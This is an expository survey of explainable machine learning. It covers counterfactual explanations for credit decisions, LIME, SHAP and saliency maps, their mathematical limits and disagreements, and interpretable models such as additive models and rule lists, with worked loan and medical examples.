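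Some problems come from the model. A lender may retrain it while the applicant is still saving. The model may also behave unexpectedly. For example, it may favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so someone who overshoots the target ends up worse off. Real lenders also set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans, so an applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may not realise that a different change would have got her a cheaper one.

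This gives the lender considerable power, because it chooses which true statement to make. It could pick the counterfactual that leads to the most profitable loan, or one that makes the refusal look like the applicant's own doing. Barocas and colleagues warn that searching for what is easiest to change may hide the fact that a decision depended mainly on something nobody can change, such as race.

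They compare counterfactuals with the notices that American lenders have long had to send to refused applicants. These usually list up to four principal reasons, such as "length of employment". The lender may choose the reasons by comparing the applicant with the average successful one, so a notice can reveal a serious disadvantage even if she can do nothing about it. But the lender does not have to state how much would have been enough, or whether the applicant's figure was too high or too low. A notice may therefore be more useful for contesting a decision, and a counterfactual for applying again.

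Max Schrems, who leads noyb, told News that one person's CRIF score, on a scale from 250 to 700, rose by 150 points after a move from Vienna to Carinthia. Hardly anyone would move across the country for a phone contract, so this is useless as advice, but it is strong grounds for a complaint because it suggests that the agency judges people by where they live.

### Possible remedies

To deal with changing models, Wachter and colleagues would treat a counterfactual as a promise that an applicant who does what the lender said will get the loan, even if the model has since changed. This would protect the applicant's efforts and give lenders a reason to choose their statements carefully. It would also oblige lenders to lend to some people whom a newer model rates as too risky, so they would probably want a time limit on the promise.

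Another remedy, which Wachter and colleagues had already recommended, is to offer the applicant several different counterfactuals and let her choose, because she knows better than the lender whether she can earn more or would rather wait. Some companies go further and offer interactive tools that let people try out changes, such as a credit score simulator from the American company Credit Karma. With such a tool, the applicant could have entered the new income and the new address together and seen that the move would not help.

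Barocas and colleagues consider these the most promising approaches but expect companies to resist them, because enough answers would reveal the model. Very few answers are enough to reveal a simple formula. An applicant might learn that either €1,400 more a month or seven more years would bring her exactly to the pass mark. If she guesses that the points simply add up, she can work out that a year is worth €200 of monthly income. A competitor with a simulator could soon reconstruct the rest of the formula.

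Barocas and colleagues propose that companies should at least disclose how they choose their explanations. They also suggest considering a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests when giving explanations, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. This would forbid a lender from steering her towards an expensive loan, though she would have trouble proving that it had. Finally, they recommend studying what people with similar starting points did to get approved, which would provide evidence, rather than guesses, about what is easy to change.

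The Court of Justice's procedure for trade secrets could help with the problem of secrecy. An authority that has the full model can search for counterfactuals itself, including those that involve sex or address, and compare them with what the agency told the customer. The agency's competitors would learn nothing from this. But someone would first have to complain, and the authority would need staff who can run the model.

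## Feature scores and heat maps

An authority that obtains a credit agency's full model still has to find out what a particular credit score depended on. Most analysts would start with feature attribution, which assigns a number to each input, such as "missed payments: −12". It can include sex and age, which a counterfactual may leave out because nobody can change them. The meaning of each number depends on how the method calculates it.

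### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model with a short formula that only has to be accurate near one input. To explain how a model classified a message, the software works as follows:

1. It splits the message into parts that a person can recognise, usually words. For a photograph it uses patches of similar pixels.
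2. It makes many copies with random words deleted or random patches greyed out.
3. It runs the model on each copy and records the output.
4. It gives a copy more weight the closer it is to the original.
5. It fits a formula that adds up points for a limited number of words, and reports those points as the explanation.

The fitted formula is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

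Here x is the original, z is a copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts the copy kept. f is the model, and g is the simple formula. D measures the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance.

The analyst chooses σ, and the choice can change the explanation. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1, meaning a loan, only if an applicant has both a steady job and a clean payment record, and otherwise outputs 0. An applicant has both. Removing neither, one or both of these gives four cases, and if LIME weights them equally, the best fit is

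g = −0.25 + 0.5 × job + 0.5 × record

The job and the record each get a score of 0.5. With a very small σ, the copy that lacks both hardly counts, and the two scores approach 1. The scores near 1 correctly describe what happens if she loses one of the two, while the scores of 0.5 are a compromise across all four cases. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which kind they are.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no short formula that fits if the model behaves irregularly even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. Here, that would reveal that the formula with equal weights is off by 0.25 in every case and gives the applicant 0.75 instead of 1. LIME cannot explain some kinds of behaviour at all. For example, no selection of patches can explain why a model classifies sepia-toned photographs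 as retro, because the tone covers the whole picture.

### SHAP

LIME is one of six methods that explain an output as a starting value plus a score for each feature, as Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out. They proposed calculating the scores with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players, and named the result SHAP. The score of feature i is

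φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. |S| and |F| are the numbers of features in these sets, and an exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known.

One can picture the formula as revealing an applicant's features one at a time and crediting each with the resulting change in the expected output. The credit may depend on the order, so the formula averages over all possible orders. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

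For the lender's points formula the order makes no difference, and each score is simply the weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the lender's customers have these averages:

| Feature | Applicant | Average customer | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,500 | €3,000 | −5 |
| Years at address | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | −12 |

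The average customer has 35 points, and the applicant's scores of −5, −2 and −12 bring her total to 16. The lender could instead compare her only with the people it approved. If they earn €3,800 on average, have lived at their address for six years and have missed no payments, their average is 50 points and her scores become −13, −6 and −15. Her low income now accounts for 38% of the gap instead of 26%, although her data and the formula are the same.

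Lundberg and Lee argued for the Shapley value by proving that only it meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. Lundberg and Lee also reported that people found SHAP's explanations closer to their own intuition, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

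The proof applies only once someone has decided what it means for a feature to be missing. That decision can determine who is right about the lender's misleading letter. Suppose the network deducts 20 points from customers who withdraw cash at the end of the month and ignores missed payments. One customer in five makes these withdrawals, and the same customers have missed a payment. The applicant is one of them.

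Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations, so v(S) is the average output for customers who share the known features. Every customer with a missed payment also withdraws cash, so learning either fact lowers the expected score equally. The withdrawals and the missed payment each get −8, and the letter seems half right. Common approximations instead treat features as independent, which gives the withdrawals −16 and the missed payment zero. This describes the network correctly, but to calculate it the software has to run the network on customers who missed a payment and never withdraw cash, and the lender's records contain no such customers.

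*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews such approximations, some for any model and some for particular types. They are necessary because the exact calculation involves every subset of features. Seven features have 128 subsets, and 20 have about a million. To interpret a "SHAP value" of −8, a customer would need to know which version the lender used and whom it compared her with.

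### Equal scores for different rules

Even exact Shapley values can conceal how a model behaves. Take three rules for the applicant with a steady job and a clean record. The first requires both, the second takes the average of the two, and the third is satisfied with either:

| Job, record | Both required | Average | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
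| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The baseline is an applicant with neither the job nor the record, written (0, 0). Under the first rule, which requires both, adding the job first changes nothing and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. If either is enough, adding the job raises the output by 1 when it comes first and by 0 when it comes second, which also averages 0.5. Under the averaging rule, the job adds 0.5 in either order. The same calculations give the record 0.5 under all three rules.

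If she loses her job, the output falls to 0 under the first rule and to 0.5 under the second, but stays at 1 under the third. Because the explanations are identical for all three rules, she could not use them to predict whether she can still get a loan. The problem is the form of the explanation, since two numbers cannot show how the inputs work together.

### From scores to heat maps

For images, developers usually turn the scores into a saliency map, which colours the pixels by their importance. Many maps rely on the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. The lender's formula has the same gradient for every applicant, namely its weights of 10, 2 and −15, but a network's gradient can differ from one input to the next. Software can calculate the gradient for all pixels at once by working backwards through the network's layers.

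A plain gradient can miss an input that matters. If a network gives full points for any income above €4,000, the gradient at €5,000 is zero because a few euros more or less change nothing. Integrated Gradients deals with this by moving step by step from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input and adding up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the rule that requires both a job and a record, written as job × record, the formula again gives each feature 0.5.

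SmoothGrad averages the heat maps of many noisy copies of an image, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. Grad-CAM uses a late layer instead of individual pixels, so its maps show broad regions rather than fine outlines.

### The impossibility theorems

The most general argument against relying on such scores is mathematical. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) consider methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline. It is linear if, roughly, the scores for a model that is a sum of parts are the sums of the parts' scores.

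The theorems concern questions about how a model behaves near one input, when the baseline includes values further away. They also assume that the model can take many shapes, as neural networks easily can. Under these conditions, a person who sees only the scores may answer such questions no better than by random guessing.

For example, suppose one network gives 10 points per thousand euros of income, like the lender's formula. A second does the same up to €2,500, but gives 20 points for incomes from just above €2,500 to €2,900, and gives the highest earners a little extra so that the average stays at 30. The applicant on €2,500 gets 25 points for income from both networks, and her income has a SHAP value of −5 in both. If she earned €300 more, she would gain three points from the first network and lose five from the second.

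Anyone who reads only the scores has to treat the two networks alike. A person who always answers that more income helps is right about the first network and wrong about the second. Someone who gives that answer 70% of the time is right 70% of the time about the first and 30% about the second. In the worst case, the two success rates cannot add up to more than 100%, and guessing with a biased coin, without seeing the scores, achieves the same total.

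Complete and linear scores therefore can't guarantee correct answers in several of their most popular uses. An applicant can't be sure from them that a change will improve her result, and a developer can't be sure how the model responds to a feature near one input. The scores also don't reliably show whether a model ignores a feature that it should ignore. Under the lender's formula, for example, an applicant with exactly the average income gets a SHAP value of zero for income, even though another €1,000 would add 10 points to her result.

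The theorems show that scores alone cannot rule out failure, not that scores fail for most of the networks people train. They also don't apply to simple models. Someone who knows that the lender adds up weighted features can divide the applicant's income score of −5 by her income gap of −0.5 thousand euros to recover the weight of 10. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. One extra run is enough to find out whether €300 more would help this applicant.

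A newer result, from three independent researchers, deserves less weight. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features largely duplicate one another. If a lender records both monthly and yearly income, for instance, chance may determine which one ranks higher. The researchers checked 305 theorems by computer and propose averaging SHAP values over several models. A computer check can confirm the steps of a proof but not that its assumptions fit a real lender's data.

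### Methods that contradict each other

Analysts often run several methods and hope that they agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of them, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

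Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets covering 4,937 criminal defendants, 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Among other things, they measured how many of the most important features two methods shared, and whether those features had the same rank and sign.

The methods disagreed more on the German loan data, which has 20 features, than on the defendant data, which has seven. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

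Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because the methods measure different things. Under the lender's formula, the gradient for income is +10 because more income raises the score, while the SHAP value is −5 because the applicant earns less than average. Krishna and colleagues would count the opposite signs as a disagreement, but both numbers are correct. Their results partly fit this explanation. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which also measures sensitivity, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, which also measures a contribution. The two groups agreed poorly with each other.

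People who use the scores seldom seem to resolve conflicts this way. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations conflicted, participants chose SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7%. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with their intuition (32%). People who choose the explanation that matches their intuition will tend to discard the one that reveals an unexpected fault.

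Krishna and colleagues also report that 12 of only 14 respondents (86%) either used a personal rule of thumb to resolve disagreements between explanations in their own work or did not know how to resolve them. The other two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This could spare analysts some confusion, but agreement is poor evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly about the loan rule that requires both a job and a clean record, yet neither shows that losing either the job or the clean record is enough to lose the loan.

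### Randomising the model

A saliency map can outline a bird without explaining why a network recognised it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. The first test replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrew the map each time. Random parameters contain nothing learned about birds, so a map that stays the same cannot explain what the original network had learned.

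In the second test they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shirt might be labelled as a shoe, and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of these labels. The network could do no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels were unrelated to what the images showed. A method that explains the connection between image and label should produce quite different maps for this network and one trained on the correct labels.

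They ran the first test on a large network trained on photographs, and both tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and items of clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network was randomized.

Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. Randomising just the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for and against the answer, but the outline of the bird remained visible. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the shape of the input shows even if the gradient is random. A doctor who saw only the outline might accept the map of a network that had learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues found that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

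*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images used, so the failures do not show which methods to abandon. If a picture contains a single object on an empty background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the object and produce similar maps. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. With these pictures, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones.

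This is a fair criticism of the ranking of methods, but a map still shouldn't be judged by its looks, since Guided Backpropagation produced convincing maps of untrained networks on ordinary photographs. A method can also pass the first test without explaining anything. A program that coloured pixels according to a random code derived from the parameters would pass, because its output would change whenever the parameters did. Adebayo and colleagues described their tests as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

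### Heat maps and radiologists

Medicine is one of the main fields where people hope to use saliency maps. A doctor could check whether a model that reports a collapsed lung based that finding on the lung or on a label in the corner of the X-ray. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, October 2022) compared maps from seven methods with the work of radiologists on ten common conditions, and all seven methods did consistently worse, as Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*.

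The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for conditions that were small or had complex shapes. This may be partly because Grad-CAM highlights broad regions and cannot trace a small nodule. The maps were worse when the model was less confident, so they help doctors least in uncertain cases, where doctors most need help.

Such a comparison measures whether the map marks the disease, not whether it marks what the model used. If a map highlights a label in the corner, the method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the model relies on the label. The results of Saporta and colleagues are therefore strong evidence against using heat maps to locate disease, but weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the model. A doctor faces much the same practical problem either way, because she cannot tell whether the method or the model has gone wrong.

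More recent studies report better figures. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps of 912 lung scans and the areas that radiologists had marked. Overlap here is the area marked by both divided by the area marked by either, so two equal-sized regions that share 84% of their area would score about 0.72. The few lesions that the maps missed were mostly very small or faint, which matches the earlier finding. The radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with the maps, but they had already read every scan once without them, so a second look may account for some of the gain.

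Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a model that classifies chest X-rays, and rated their plausibility at 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from images that the model had classified correctly, so the review cannot show how the maps look when the model is wrong. Nine percent of the maps showed attention to artefacts in the image, so in those cases the model may have been right for the wrong reason.

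### Newer tests of faithfulness

Researchers have since focused on testing scores against the model, usually by removing inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after removing the highest-scoring features, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those features, and a small drop is good. Some evaluations also check whether the scores add up to the output, which SHAP's formula guarantees.

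The two removal measures can contradict each other. Suppose an explanation names only the steady job as the reason for the loan:

| Rule | Output without the job | Output with only the job | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 0 | 0 | Best possible comprehensiveness, worst possible sufficiency |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | Worst possible comprehensiveness, best possible sufficiency |

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines this problem for these and other measures. A company could call its explanations faithful by picking whichever measure gives the better result, so readers learn little from the claim unless the company names the measure it used.

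The tests also depend on what replaces a removed input. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the ranking of methods is highly sensitive to this choice. Healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray, for example, so painting part of a lung black changes the picture much less than painting a rib black. Blurring the same areas could instead change the lung more than the rib. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses unit tests, an idea from software engineering, to check one small piece of behaviour at a time. If the behaviour is known beforehand, as with the three loan rules, the right answer is not in dispute, but success on small cases may not carry over to a large network.

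*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition. Scores are faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated margin of error, and the model was trained on changes of that kind. Gradients fail this standard because they describe the effects of tiny changes, while people care about larger ones, such as deleting a sentence. Removal methods fail because a text full of gaps is unfamiliar to the model, which may respond to the gaps themselves. The proposed remedy is to train the model on texts with gaps, which developers can do but which is of little use to an authority that has to examine a finished model.

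*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP inside a language model by comparing the scores of 116 internal features with the effects of artificially changing those features. Larger scores tended to go with larger effects, but the correlation was only about 0.26 in a linear model of the features and 0.28 in a small neural network. A correlation of 0.26 means that the ranking by score accounts for about 7% of the variation in the ranking by effect.

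SHAP did not predict the direction of the effects. The linear model's own weights did much better, with a correlation of 0.41. This may be because, as in the lender's formula, the sign of a SHAP value depends on whether the input is above or below average, while a weight gives the effect of increasing the input. The scores were closer to the effects when the researchers changed only the last piece of the text, so part of the mismatch may come from the experiment.

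### Finding a faulty shortcut

Feature scores have nevertheless exposed serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that classified messages from online discussion groups as about Christianity or atheism. The model correctly classified 94% of messages it had not been trained on, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. After the headers were removed, the model relied on the names of people who posted often.

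The accuracy figure could not reveal this fault because the test messages had the same headers. Anyone can verify this without trusting LIME, by counting the word in the training data or deleting it and rerunning the model. Ribeiro and colleagues mention another case, in which patients' ID numbers were closely linked to their diagnoses in the data. A developer who sees an ID number among the top reasons for a diagnosis knows at once that something is wrong.

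Defenders of feature scores can accept much of the criticism. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. Scores don't have to be right every time for this purpose. If they lead a developer to suspect ten faults and five are real, she has found five faults and wasted some time on the others.

An applicant who is refused a loan cannot run the model to check what the scores suggest, but a regulator can. A high score for the applicant's address is a good reason to investigate, but a low score does not clear the lender, because the model may use the address in combination with other features or in ways that cancel out on average. A company can also deliberately build a model that discriminates but still produces innocent-looking scores. The regulator should test whether the address matters by changing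 it in a large number of real applications and counting how many decisions change.

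## Models simple enough to read, and what people do with explanations

A regulator can check whether the lender's formula uses an applicant's address just by reading the formula. The best-known argument for using models that people can read comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong.

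Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the lender's formula does. But another method, which produced written rules, learned the rule that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that lowered their risk of death.

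The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned that might endanger patients. They chose logistic regression instead, where they could correct the error by changing the weight for asthma.

Testing a model on past patients cannot reveal this kind of error, because a model that rates asthma patients as low-risk predicts past deaths more accurately. Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls a model with this pattern good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

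### Additive models

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the pneumonia datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, with a generalised additive model. The lender's formula gives 10 points for every thousand euros of income, however much the applicant earns. An additive model replaces this straight line with a curve whose shape it learns from the data:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

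Here p is the probability of death, β is a starting value, and each fᵢ is the curve for one feature. Each fᵢⱼ gives extra points for a combination of two features, so a lender's model could learn that missed payments matter only for people on low incomes. The logarithm on the left converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

In the pneumonia model, the starting value of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being over 85 adds about 0.35, which raises the risk to 14%, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, which raises it to at least 30%. If asthma subtracted 0.3, a 30% risk would fall to 24%. The explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself, and a doctor can follow every step.

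The doctor can also look through the curves before the hospital uses the model on anyone. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma error this way, and could remove it by deleting or redrawing that curve. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, AAAS's summary of a talk by Caruana, nobody had noticed the pattern for chest pain in the 1990s because the rule-learning system had no rule about it. So the researchers had been right to suspect that the networks contained more than one dangerous pattern.

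With feature attributions, the researchers might also have discovered that asthma lowered a network's predictions. But they could not have been sure they had found every such pattern, and the network would have had no separate asthma curve for them to delete.

Repairing even a readable model takes knowledge that the data do not contain. If nearly all asthma patients received intensive care, the records cannot show how many would have died without it, so a doctor has to choose the model's new value for asthma. Deleting the asthma feature and retraining the model may not help, because related features, such as wheezing, could take over part of its effect.

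Additive models can also become too large to read. Caruana and colleagues built one with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They suggest showing doctors only the terms that matter most for each patient. For one patient with a 93% risk, the main reasons were 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. Each term's contribution is exact, but a doctor who reads only the top terms will not find a mistake in the others.

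### Rule lists

A rule list is even easier to read. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested within two years. The user starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
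4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

People could have written these rules, but a program called CORELS learned them from data. It searches for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the cases. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the program uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

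The rules can be readable and still be unfair. The first rule predicts that an 18-year-old man with no criminal record will be arrested. But his lawyer can see this immediately and object, which would be much harder if the same assumption were part of a score with a hundred inputs.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin's first argument against explaining black boxes is that post-hoc explanations are unreliable. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, she argues, it could replace the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a defendant cannot tell whether his own case is among the other 10%.

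An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while giving the wrong reasons. American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to assess defendants. The news organisation ProPublica imitated the score with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that includes race can imitate a score that uses only age and criminal history.

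This part of her argument applies mainly to explanations presented as a summary of a model or as all the reasons for a decision. It is less convincing for counterfactual explanations, which can be true without describing the whole model.

Her next premise is that interpretable models are often just as accurate, at least for tables whose columns mean something to people, such as age or income. She also argues that opaque models cause practical problems even when they predict well. COMPAS, for example, does not factor in how serious the current charge is, and a judge who does not know this cannot adjust for it.

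Complicated scores also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of its forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms that have three entries.

Rudin concludes that policymakers should consider banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither proposal assumes that an interpretable model always performs as well as a black box. The second would also produce evidence on how often one does, although a company selling a black box would have little reason to try hard to make the interpretable model accurate.

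She expects the main resistance to be commercial, since it is hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Readable models can also take more work to make. One of her medical collaborators spent months trying to build a points system by hand before using a program to do it.

### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin's most famous comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. She reports that the rule list and COMPAS have similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and she believes it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret score was no better than a few simple rules, but it does not test whether a neural network would do better. She cites other studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as interpretable ones, and these are more relevant.

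Credit scoring is a better test. In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes on FICO's data, though she was a competitor herself.

The hospital data of Caruana and colleagues also support her. The table gives the AUC of each model:

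| Model | Deaths from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (many decision trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models matched or beat the two methods that are hard to read. The table leaves out neural networks, but those from the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them about level with the best additive model. On the other pneumonia dataset, however, logistic regression scored 0.09 lower than a network, so a readable model can be much less accurate if it has the wrong form.

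Rudin suggests that good readable models may be common because a limited set of past cases seldom determines a single best model. Many different models fit almost equally well, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. This is plausible, but it also means that two equally accurate models may give the same applicant different decisions. Rudin welcomes having many models to choose from because experts can pick the one they find easiest to understand, but an applicant who is refused a loan may object that an equally accurate model would have approved it.

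Newer methods have made Rudin's premise less certain for lending. Two pre-trained networks had the best average results in Baesens and colleagues' comparison of credit-risk methods. Nubank's network reads raw transactions, which are not a table of meaningful features, so Rudin's claim hardly covers it. The value the bank placed on a small gain in AUC also suggests that lenders will not willingly give up even small differences in performance.

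Rudin answers that readability can improve accuracy. In her work predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained significantly more by interpreting the results and correcting faults in the data. A lender could do the same with an additive model, or use one to find the faults and then train a network on the corrected data.

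### Images and text

Short formulas do not work for photographs, because no pixel means anything by itself. Rudin's alternative is a prototype network. During training, it picks out parts of the images as typical examples, or prototypes, such as the head of a blue jay. It then compares parts of each new picture with these prototypes and bases its answer on the weighted sum of the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

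"This head looks like that head" is therefore a faithful account of the network's last step. But an ordinary network calculates the similarity, and it may not compare the features a person would. A birdwatcher might assume the two heads match because of their colour, when the network responded to the blurred leaves behind them.

Text raises a similar difficulty. An additive model can give points for each word, but the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and points for pairs of words would capture only part of this effect. No model short enough to read can write essays or answer questions on arbitrary subjects. Rudin's proposed ban would not affect systems that can, since it applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists.

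Rudin accepts that post-hoc explanations can find faults in black-box models. She mentions a network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appeared on images from a certain type of machine, and says even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this.

### Reading the formula and missing the mistake

A faithful explanation does not necessarily lead to a better decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula like the lender's.

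The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups, four of which had a model. Two of these four saw the model's formula, and two saw only its predictions. In each pair, one group's model used two features and the other's used eight. The fifth group had no model. The four groups with a model received the same prediction for each apartment, so any difference between them had to come from how the researchers presented the model. For each apartment, participants in these groups guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

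People who saw the two-feature model's formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw eight features and no formula. Following them more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people using it.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not, even though seeing it might have been expected to help them spot the problem. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, had the same result.

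The explanation was completely faithful because it was the formula itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. This would fit their finding that the visible eight-feature formula led to the worst price estimates for ordinary apartments. In his summary of DARPA's user studies, Turek had also reported that the effort of interpreting explanations could make people perform worse.

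The participants were online workers with no special knowledge of property, so estate agents might have done better. But many people who use AI systems at work are not experts in the model's subject either.

### Agreeing more often

Explanations can also make people too willing to accept advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran studies on three datasets with an AI system about as accurate as the participants. People working with the system did better than either people or the system alone, but explanations did not increase this benefit. They made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether it was right or wrong.

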